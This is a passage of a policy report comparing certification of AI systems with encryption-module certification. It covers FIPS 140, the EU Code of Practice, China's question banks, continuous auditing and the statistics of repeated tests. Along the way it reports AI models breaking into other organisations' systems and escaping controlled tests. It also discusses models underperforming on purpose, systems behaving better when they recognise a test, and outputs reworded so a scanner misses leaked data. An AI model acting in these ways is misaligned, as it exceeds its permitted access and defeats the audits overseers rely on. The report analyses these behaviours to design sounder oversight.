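1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A test with 300 inputs has a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one input in 100, but only a 0.03% chance of finding one that affects one in a million, so test designers have to add unusual cases deliberately. Correct answers also don't prove that a module is secure. The chips with the ROCA flaw produced keys that worked, and some of those chips had FIPS certificates.

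For AI, a spoofing test's specification might fix the kinds of mask, the materials, the lighting and the number of attempts. The laboratory would make new masks for every assessment.

AI tests, however, are rarely as exact as encryption tests. A correct encryption module passes every new set of inputs, so a failure always means something is wrong. Suppose a face-identification system lets in 4% of masks in the long run and the limit is 5%. In a test with 1,000 fresh attempts, it would exceed the limit about 5% of the time by chance. The new masks might also be better made than the last ones. A laboratory could check for this by testing a few stored systems on each new batch, as in linking. The specification's limit would also have to allow for chance.

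Fresh items also do nothing against a new kind of mask until someone adds it to the specification.

### Lattice cryptography: a new attack, but no withdrawal

Large quantum computers could break much of the encryption now in use, so NIST has standardised replacements called post-quantum algorithms. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on hard mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A new quantum attack on problems of this type, which the AI company Anthropic found using one of its models, became public in November 2026.

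Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later, as members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), they published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the two NIST standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The attack matters because it means security would grow much more slowly with key size than cryptographers had believed.

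An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²) steps.

| Key size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps | 2⁵¹²⁰ steps |

The new method is clearly worse for an attacker than existing methods at the smaller size and far better at the larger size, where it is still impossible to carry out.

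On 3 December, seventeen days after Anthropic first contacted the cryptographers, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST was judging its own work, but the outside group had already published its reasoning, and Anthropic had published the mathematics for anyone to check. The group expects the attack to improve. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine algorithms that rest on different mathematics, and to design systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly.

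The cryptographers compared the resources needed for the new attack with those needed for earlier ones, and their answer applies to every module that implements the algorithms correctly. In an EUCC re-assessment, by contrast, a laboratory attacks one product again. AI assessors would have to try a new jailbreak on each system, because it may work on one chatbot and fail on another. They could still copy the practice of publishing a quick judgement on how serious a new attack is before deciding which certificates to reopen.

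The lattice results left the standards in place, but other news made the move to them more urgent. On 2 December, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made unpublished discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's existing plan for retiring the older algorithms. RSA, one of the most widely used, is due for formal deprecation by 2030.

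Agencies that want to migrate quickly have few validated modules to choose from. Hurst found that only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA. OpenSSL, a software library that many products use for encryption, added both in April 2025, but its module received a certificate about 19 months later. Companies that build on OpenSSL still have to add the validated module to their products and test it. Hurst points out that a buyer can face a deadline to migrate when no available product meets the validation rules.

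### Waiting for security fixes

A FIPS 140 certificate covers an exact version of a module, so after a security fix customers may have to choose between certified and repaired software, as under Common Criteria. The programme has a route for revalidating a module after a security fix, which Corsec notes was open even to modules with interim certificates. But fixes can still take time to reach users. Hurst describes products with the encryption library built into the program itself. Updating the library on the computer doesn't fix these products, so customers have to wait for the manufacturer to release a new build.

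Evidence of the resulting harm is mostly anecdotal. 808bits describes a certified YubiKey, a small login device, that was weaker than the ordinary model because of a flaw in the self-tests that FIPS requires. The same post quotes an unnamed sales engineer who said that over 90% of one vendor's customers who buy FIPS-enabled hardware switch off FIPS mode. SamSearch's *FIPS 140-2 Sunset Presents Compliance Challenges for Government Contractors* quotes an anonymous forum post whose writer accepts a historical certificate if a new one is in the queue, because they consider unpatched systems the greater risk. These accounts suggest that some users and assessors work around the rules, but they do not show how often agencies postpone a repair to keep a certificate.

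The certified version can be old before its certificate arrives, even if it has no security flaw. Amazon's AWS-LC 5 module entered review in late October 2026, before version 4 received its certificates in November. AI developers release changes much faster. An average validation took 348 days, and a company that updated its chatbot's safety filter every week would go through about 50 versions in that time. The certificate would describe the first.

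## General-purpose AI in the EU and generative AI in China: duties to keep tests current

Under the EU's rules for the most capable AI models and China's rules for public chatbots, the company that provides the model must keep testing it and is also expected to keep the tests up to date. Neither set of rules uses a multi-year product certificate, which would soon be out of date for a product that changes every week.

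### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. No notified body takes part, but providers must evaluate these models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

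The Act doesn't name tests. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a Code of Practice to fill this gap, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, "beyond best practice", which is a stricter standard than most laws that use the term set. A test that most AI companies consider good may therefore not meet it. Signatories may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

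### Which evaluations the Code requires

Every signatory must assess four risks: that the model helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it enables large cyberattacks, that it manipulates people on a large scale, and that humans lose control of it. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They can use question sets, benchmarks, simulated attacks or studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Part of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers may find behaviour nobody expected.

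The Code contains no test suite or pass mark. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, based on capabilities it can measure, and explains which tiers are acceptable. The signatory must include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin.

The Code requires test results to be accurate, reproducible and informative about how the model behaves outside the test. One way to show accuracy is to keep test data out of the training data. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as people who might misuse the model would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

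Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too. A signatory can go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### When a better test triggers a new assessment

Before a model goes on the market, the signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report with the evaluation results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined those reasons.

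| What has happened | Deadline for the update |
|---|---|
| The signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the report | Before it releases the change |
| People use the model in new ways | A reasonable time |
| This model or a similar one causes a serious incident or a near miss | A reasonable time |
| Evaluation methods improve materially, or old results turn out to be unreliable | A reasonable time |
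| None of these, but the model is one of the signatory's most capable | Six months after the last report, with exceptions |

Each of these requires a full new risk assessment, although the signatory can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. The signatory must give the AI Office the new report, with a version number, a date and a list of changes, within five business days of approving it.

The fourth row covers a case that the AI Act's rules on certificates don't settle. Suppose a provider tests a model in January 2027 and concludes that it can't guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. In June, researchers publish a better test that lets the model use laboratory software, and similar models do far better on it than on the old one. The provider now has to reconsider its conclusion, even though it hasn't changed its model. Under the EU's cybersecurity scheme, by contrast, a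 new attack doesn't automatically trigger a re-assessment.

The six-month rule is less useful here, because it doesn't apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report. For an unchanged model, updating the report depends on whether the provider recognises that the new test matters. The provider makes that judgement first, and "a reasonable time" could mean weeks or months. The Code limits this discretion a little by requiring each report to list foreseeable conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the provider can't easily argue that it was irrelevant.

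The third row also applies to incidents at other companies. If one company's model breaks out of a test environment, competitors with similar models may have to update their own reports.

### Relying on a model that has already been assessed

A signatory can skip some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no reason to consider it unsafe.

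The new model has to meet three conditions. The signatory must foresee no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question. The model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, where a high score suggests greater risk. And the signatory must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the new model qualifies, the signatory doesn't need external evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates.

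This works much like the US rule that lets a medical device rely on an earlier one, and it depends heavily on the benchmark. In the invented example below, both models score near the maximum on the old question set, so they look equally dangerous.

| | Old question set | Harder question set |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 95% | 40% |
| New model | 95% | 70% |

The harder set shows that the new model has much more knowledge. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should rule out the old set once a better one exists. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

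### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office asked more than 30 companies for information, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

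The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In September a Commission spokesman had mentioned recalling models as a last resort (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

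*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts have doubts about how far these powers extend, particularly since models keep escaping from controlled tests. A Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, although the Code also requires signatories to assess risks during development.

Staffing is another limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100. A small team can read reports from a few companies, but it would struggle to check independently whether each company had noticed every important new test.

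### China's question banks

China's rules are much more specific about numbers. They cover generative AI services, such as chatbots, that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

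Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from subverting the state to promoting terrorism and violence. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The provider builds three banks of test questions and draws a random sample from each.

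| Type of question | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could produce any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

For the first bank, the provider needs one sample for people to check and at least one more for software to check. The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender and health, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing every sensitive question, as it could on AILuminate.

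TC260-003 recommends that providers update the first two banks at least once a month. This interval and the minimum bank sizes are only recommendations, and missing them doesn't affect the overall result. The binding rule is only to update these two banks "in a timely manner". GB/T 45654-2025 has the 90% pass mark in its main text, but the bank sizes, monthly interval and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) also lists the whole standard as recommended. Regulators may still expect providers to follow all of it.

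Neither document specifies how much of a question bank must change each month, so replacing a single question would count as an update. Providers must monitor the model regularly and repeat their safety assessment after important updates to it, but neither document sets a date for testing an unchanged chatbot on the new questions. A chatbot's last full assessment could therefore be a year old even if the bank was updated a month ago.

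### From the question bank to registration

Providers include the test results in their registration, known as filing. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the draft of TC260-003 supports China's 2023 Interim Measures, the regulations on generative AI. Under TC260-003, a provider should assess its service before filing, either itself or through an outside agency, and submit the report.

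The report must give a result for each requirement, with evidence. If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for safety and the manager responsible for legal compliance must all sign. The legal representative can also fill one of the other two roles. A provider that misses a pass mark can still submit its report, with an overall result of "partially met", but it must explain what it has tried and how it plans to comply. It can also argue that a different measure works equally well.

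GB/T 45654-2025 also supports filing, but it leaves out the rules on signatures and partial results. It adds step-by-step methods for checking each requirement, which providers, regulators and outside agencies can use.

TC260-003 also requires a provider that builds its service on someone else's model to use one already on file with the authorities. A start-up launching a chatbot this way therefore depends on the model developer's filing as well as its own.

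### Who chooses the questions, and what the records prove

| | EU Code of Practice | Chinese standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test items | The provider, and usually external evaluators | The provider or an agency it hires |
| Who sets the pass mark | The provider | The standards bodies |
| What the regulator sees | All relevant results, with at least five sample inputs and outputs per evaluation | The assessment report and its evidence |
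| What the public sees | A summary, if this is necessary to reduce the risks | No publication of test results required |

The Code lets external evaluators keep their questions secret even from the provider, which may not store or analyse their tests without permission. AILuminate also uses hidden prompts, but there one organisation runs the same test on every model. Under the Code, two providers can use different tests, so a buyer can't compare their results.

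A signatory must keep detailed records of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also record why it considered a method best practice or state of the art. If someone misuses the model in 2030, the signatory can show what it tested in 2027, how it ran the tests, and what it knew about better methods, but not that it met a legal threshold, because none existed.

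A Chinese provider's report shows that its chatbot met a threshold on a certain date, with at least 90% of the sampled answers acceptable. But the questions change, and the standards don't require providers to keep old versions of the question bank. Without the old questions, nobody can check later how hard the test was, or run them again to find out whether the chatbot or the test has changed.

### Can a provider know when it has done enough?

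A provider that must follow the state of the art has no clear point at which it can stop updating its tests. Researchers keep publishing new evaluation methods, and the provider can't be sure which ones the AI Office will consider material. Nannini and colleagues describe a similar problem for companies building AI agents in early 2026, when they had to rely on their own judgement and on expert publications because the AI Office had issued no specific guidance.

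The Code reduces this uncertainty. The European Commission (2025) confirms that providers can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act. The law firm AKD, in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, expects signatories to have more legal certainty than companies that comply in another way. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has released a sample safety framework that closely follows the Code's topics and that any company may copy.

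These replies are fairly convincing about procedure, because a provider can know that it needs external evaluators, records and an updated report. They are less convincing about substance, because a provider cannot learn from any document whether a particular virology test is still good enough. The AI Office's reaction to the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that even companies with large safety teams can misjudge what the regulator wants, though those documents concerned incidents and may not have been Model Reports.

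The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code on a regular cycle, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office in between. The guidance would help most if it named methods that the office no longer accepts. Providers would then have a minimum to plan around and could still use better methods.

### Can a provider write itself an easy test?

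China's fixed pass marks avoid that uncertainty, but a provider that writes its own questions can write easy ones. GB/T 45654-2025 limits this by requiring at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the provider can use the other 870 on whichever risks its chatbot handles best.

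There is also no pass mark for individual risks. Suppose a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to every question on nine of the 12 risks to businesses and individuals, which include violating people's privacy and endangering their health. With 20 questions on each of the nine, it fails 180 of the 2,000 questions. If it answers the rest acceptably, it scores 91% and passes. If the provider had divided the questions equally among all 31 risks, the same chatbot would have scored about 71%.

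GB/T 45654-2025 suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to fix a chatbot, but the standard doesn't require a separate bank for the final assessment, so a high score may show only that the chatbot has learned those particular questions.

In the standards' defence, managers have to sign the 2024 report, and a false one would be risky for them. Regulators can also apply the published methods with their own questions. However, there is little evidence of what happens in practice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both documents. It considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the 2025 standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models so quickly.

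The EU's Code has a similar weakness, since signatories choose their own evaluations and limits. CSET nevertheless judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. External evaluators, if a signatory can find them, make it harder to hide that a test is easy.

A regulator could check at little cost whether a provider's questions are too easy by adding a few hundred secret questions of its own, spread evenly across the risks. If a chatbot gave acceptable answers to 97% of the provider's questions but only 80% of the regulator's, then probably either the provider's questions were too easy or the chatbot had learned them. The regulator would need to replace its questions regularly to keep them secret.

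## Continuous auditing: certificates tied to live measurements

A Chinese chatbot provider can update its question bank every month without running the chatbot on the new questions. Under continuous auditing, software tests an AI system on a schedule, compares each result with a limit, and updates the system's status. A certificate would then depend on recent measurements rather than on one assessment that may be years old.

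ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) is the most detailed description of this method for AI. It is a technical specification, TS 104 008, from one of the EU's three recognised standards organisations. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) presents the method as supporting the AI Act's post-market monitoring duties. But the Act does not require continuous auditing, and because the specification is not a harmonised standard, following it gives no presumption of conformity.

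### From a legal requirement to a weekly measurement

The provider begins with scoping, which means collecting every requirement that applies to the system, from laws and standards to company policies and customers' demands. If two conflict, the law comes first, then harmonised standards, then everything else.

Next, the provider makes these requirements measurable by software. It picks qualities such as accuracy or privacy, identifies the risks to each, and writes a requirement for each risk. Every requirement needs a metric, a measurement method and a frequency. The provider must justify any pass mark by the system's intended use. All of this goes into a machine-readable plan that also configures the testing software.

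One of ETSI's invented examples is an assistant that summarises customer-support tickets and drafts replies. The risk is that it leaks personal data. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects such data. The limit is 0.5%, because the scanner's false alarms would make a limit of zero impractical. The software runs the scan every week and whenever the provider releases a new model. It finds a rate of 0.3%, so the assistant's status is "conformant".

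The example report omits the number of outputs scanned. Three leaks in 1,000 outputs would give 0.3%, but would only show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.8%. Thirty leaks in 10,000 would lower that upper bound to 0.4%. The specification requires providers to identify sources of uncertainty but only recommends quantifying the variability, and the example simply compares 0.3% with 0.5%.

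An assessment can start on a schedule, after an update, or in response to an event such as a security anomaly or a change in the data. In the other example, a model forecasts sales for an online shop, and the software checks every day whether recent data still resemble the training data. It uses the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of the training data in category i, and aᵢ is the share of recent data. Suppose half of the sales in the training data came from mobile phones, and now three quarters do. The index is 0.25 × ln(0.75/0.5) − 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.27. This is also the value in the example, where the limit is 0.20, so the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)" and the provider has eight days to retrain the model.

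The index shows that customers have changed, but the forecasts may still be good. A system can therefore lose its status even though neither the product nor the test has changed. The example report mentions three consecutive days above the limit, but the general rules do not specify how many bad results lead to a loss of status. They only require the status to be revoked or adjusted when results deviate from the limits.

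### Who decides the status

In self-assessment, the provider reviews the report and records the status itself. In a third-party assessment, an outside body receives the report and evidence and reaches its own conclusion. A certification body can use the results of either to issue or revoke a certificate.

ETSI describes a "living certificate" that the certification body's software could renew or revoke automatically. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for the decision. A notified body could hardly revoke an AI Act certificate immediately in this way, because it has to give reasons and allow the provider time to fix the problem.

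Whichever route it takes, the provider writes the measurement plan and runs the measurements. An outside auditor verifies or accepts the plan "where applicable".

### When the metric itself changes

Suppose the ticket assistant's provider installs a better scanner that finds twice as many leaks. The measured rate rises from 0.3% to 0.6%, and the assistant becomes non-conformant even though it leaks no more than before. The specification states that revised requirements can significantly affect the results, and it requires the provider to have a procedure for updating its metrics. But it doesn't include a transition period or require the provider to run the old and new scanners side by side.

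The approval rules also have a gap. Stakeholders, such as customers and regulators, approve the measurement plan at the start and review it again only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements collected during scoping. A new scanner or a looser limit does not count as such a change if the underlying law stays the same. A provider that assesses itself could apparently raise the limit from 0.5% to 0.7% without asking anyone.

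The record-keeping rules are more helpful. The provider must be able to trace each result to the plan behind it and must keep versions of its documents. If it also keeps the assistant's old outputs, it can run the new scanner on them to check whether the assistant or the scanner has changed. Laboratories can reinterpret stored antibiotic measurements similarly. In the example, the provider could go back 180 days, which is how long it keeps its evidence. Old outputs can't show how the assistant responds to a new jailbreak, so the provider would have to run the system again, and comparing the two suite versions would require linking.

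### Certificates and evidence that lapse

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "live certification" for the most advanced AI developers. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed it. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

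It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a capability change should trigger a new certification. Their examples of conditions all concern the product, but a certifier could add one about the test, such as requiring that no newer version of the suite has been out for more than three months.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives each piece of evidence its own review date and, where needed, an expiry date. The developer also records which components the evidence depends on and how strongly. A change to one component then affects only the evidence that depends on it.

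| Size of the change | Component is critical to the evidence | Component is relevant | Component is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person checks the evidence | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Minor | The developer repeats the test | A person checks the evidence | Nothing happens |
| Major | The evidence no longer counts | The developer repeats the test | A person checks the evidence |

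This is more practical than AILuminate's rule, under which a developer loses the right to advertise its grade after even a small repair. But, as Srivastava points out, many small patches could add up to a large change without triggering a retest. The listed components include the model, the prompts and the monitoring setup, but not the test suite. A certifier could add the suite as a critical component, so that a minor revision would require a retest and a major one would invalidate the old result.

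deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, would replace the plain statement that a system complies with a more limited claim. The claim gives a maximum failure rate for a declared mix of uses, a level of confidence and the number of cases it covers. It also names a fallback, which takes over if monitoring raises an alarm, the system changes or the claim expires.

For a failure limit of 5% and a confidence level of 97.5%, a system may fail at most 11 of 400 test cases, or 2.75%. It must do clearly better than the limit because the test has to allow for luck. A maker could still cheat by declaring a mix with too many easy cases, so deVadoss proposes a penalty that grows with the difference between the declared mix and actual use. In simulations without a penalty, makers whose systems exceeded the limit obtained certification about 46% of the time. Honest declarations would have reduced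 this to 0.2%.

deVadoss argues that the AI Act has no expiry, which overlooks the four- and five-year limits on certificates. The criticism does apply to the many high-risk systems whose providers only sign a declaration. It is also true that an AI Act certificate need not state any level of confidence.

### What has been tried

The ETSI method's predecessor came from IML4E, a European research project. ITEA's *Continuous certification for MLOps* describes how assessment results would lead to a certificate or its revocation. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) reports a limited trial of the ETSI method on a system that answers questions about medical images. The trial used only part of a questionnaire from IG-NB, a group of German notified bodies. It shows that such guidelines can be turned into measurements, but not how a certificate holder would behave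 if it could lose the certificate over one week of poor results.

*Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, confirms that the institute played a key role in the ETSI specification. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (2026) extends continuous assessment to the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

None of the other three proposals has been put into practice. Brundage and colleagues point to similar principles in aviation and information security, but nobody has yet run their full scheme for AI. deVadoss's results come from calculations and simulations, and Srivastava's main example is an invented customer-support agent that issues refunds.

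Continuous auditing may be hard to scale for AI systems, as it has been for cloud services. *EMERALD* (2025), a research project on continuous cloud certification, lists competing certification schemes and incompatible tools among the main obstacles. A common language for exchanging evidence exists, but few organisations have adopted it.

AIUC-1, a private certification for AI agents, is already in operation. Zeltser reports that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate lasts 12 months, but only if technical testing is done at least every three months. The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributed to the standard, likewise describes quarterly attack tests and an annual review of controls. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists separate quarterly third-party tests for harmful answers and for answers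 outside the agent's permitted scope.

The test changes too. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says the standard is revised every quarter, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes more than 5,000 attack scenarios that also change quarterly. A buyer shown a January certificate should therefore ask for the latest quarterly result and the version of the scenarios used to produce it.

These descriptions come mostly from organisations that helped write the standard, audit against it or sell related services. They explain the rules but don't show how often an agent fails a retest or loses its certificate. Zeltser also reports that the start-up runs the quarterly retests itself, which gives it control over both the standard and the results. Two of Brundage's co-authors work at the start-up.

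### False alarms from repeated testing

The invented face-identification system from the section on FIPS 140, which lets in 4% of masks against a limit of 5%, would fail about 5% of tests with 1,000 fresh attempts by chance. If a laboratory repeats the test every month for four years, the chance of at least one false failure is

1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 91%

Suspending the certificate after one failure would therefore punish almost every maker in this position. Requiring failures in two consecutive months reduces the chance of suspension to about 11%, but real faults then take longer to detect. The laboratory could instead repeat a failed test immediately with new masks.

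The table compares these rules. If the true rate rises to 5.5%, the system has about a 73% chance of failing each test. At 6%, the chance is about 90%.

| Rule for suspension | False suspension within 48 months | Average months to detect a rise to 5.5% | Average months to detect a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 91% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Failures in two consecutive months | 11% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
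| Failure confirmed by an immediate retest | 11% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The immediate retest protects against false alarms about as well as waiting a month, and it detects real faults sooner. It requires an extra test only after a failure.

All these figures assume that the errors are independent, which they may not be if, for example, the same technician makes unusually good masks for both tests. If an accidental failure raises the chance of a second one from 5% to 50%, the chance of a false suspension within four years is about 70% under either two-failure rule. A different laboratory should therefore do the retest if possible.

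More frequent tests make the problem worse. A daily test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of raising at least one false alarm in four years, again assuming the tests are independent.

Small faults are hard to detect even with continuous monitoring. When a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% in one of deVadoss's simulations, the monitor raised an alarm after 55 more cases on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm within the next 1,000 cases in just 45% of runs.

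Repeated testing also gives bad systems more chances to pass. deVadoss simulated a deployment that applied for certification 24 times. Each time, the system had a 70% chance of being good, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise, its failure rate was exactly at the 5% limit, which counts as unacceptable.

| Rule for repeated applications | Good systems certified | Simulations with at least one wrong certificate |
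|---|---|---|
| Use the same test every time | 94% | 23% |
| Halve the permitted risk of error each time | 21% | 1% |
| Earn more permitted risk with each pass, and lose some with each failure | 92% | 34% |

Repeatedly halving the permitted risk prevents nearly all wrong certificates, but eventually even good systems can hardly pass. The third rule, α-investing, guarantees that only a small share of certificates will be wrong. deVadoss prefers it to using the same test every time, which has no such guarantee. But in this simulation, using the same test certified more good systems and made fewer mistakes, so the case for α-investing depends on how much a regulator values the guarantee.

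### Cost, access and gaming

Continuous auditing could be too expensive for small providers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a leading AI developer would pay $300,000 to $600,000 for their most basic audit and several million dollars a year for the highest levels, which include continuous access. A small company that only scans its logs would pay far less, but it would still need monitoring software and people who understand both AI and auditing.

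Providers can share some of this cost. ETSI lets a provider reuse a plan for similar systems and draw on a supplier's assessment results through a data link, so a company selling a hiring tool could use the model developer's latest results. Srivastava's table also saves money by limiting how much evidence a change affects.

Physical tests are harder to make cheaper because someone has to make the masks and hold them up to the camera every month. The system's logs are little help, because they record whom it let in but not which of those people were impostors.

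Checking small groups can also require large samples. Suppose a system fails for 15% of a group that makes up 1% of its users, and for 2% of everyone else. deVadoss calculates that an audit of 400 random cases would still certify the system about 85% of the time. Random sampling would require about 31,200 cases to check this group properly. An auditor who can identify the group in advance would need about 312 cases from it.

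Auditors also need reliable evidence. If the provider supplies all the data, a certifier may not notice that the worst logs are missing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and work in secure environments where the company can't watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only with small systems that were not in public use.

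A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. deVadoss proposes that the auditor secretly choose, before real cases arrive, which ones to examine, and publish a sealed record of the choice so that nobody can alter it later. Suppose a system fails 6% of real cases, above the 5% limit, but recognises every ordinary test and fails 60% less often there. It would pass the ordinary audit 74% of the time and the secret one only 0.2% of the time. The secret audit works only if someone independent can later establish whether each outcome was right. They can check a drafted reply by reading it, but they may never learn whether a system responded correctly to a stranger who walked through a door.

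A provider that sees its score every week can also learn to improve the score without improving the system. The ticket assistant might start spelling out phone numbers in words, which the scanner could miss. An auditor could counter this by having people read a random sample of replies and keeping some checks secret. With each new check, the auditor would again have to decide how to treat results from the old ones.

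### What a buyer can rely on

A fixed certificate would not stop a door system from getting worse, and its buyer might find out only after a break-in. But a status that could change tomorrow may be of little use to a company choosing a system for the next five years. deVadoss compares the proposed claims to US airworthiness certificates, which remain effective only while the aircraft is properly maintained. Airlines evidently still buy aircraft on those terms. The comparison is weaker for new tests, because an airline can plan its maintenance but a buyer of AI cannot plan for a new kind of mask.

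Stopping the system also has a cost, which deVadoss compares with the harm from one failure. Suppose an AI system starts failing in 20% of cases, while its human replacement fails in only 1%. Switching avoids an average of 0.19 failures per case, so it is worth doing only if the replacement's extra cost per case is less than 19% of the harm from one failure. A regulator that counts only the AI's failures would favour switching it off however much the replacement costs.

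A buyer can prepare for this by agreeing with the maker on who will repeat a failed test, how long a repair may take and what will replace the system in the meantime, such as a guard at the door. The contract could also distinguish a single failed measurement from a failure confirmed by a second laboratory, so that one unlucky batch of masks would not close the entrance.
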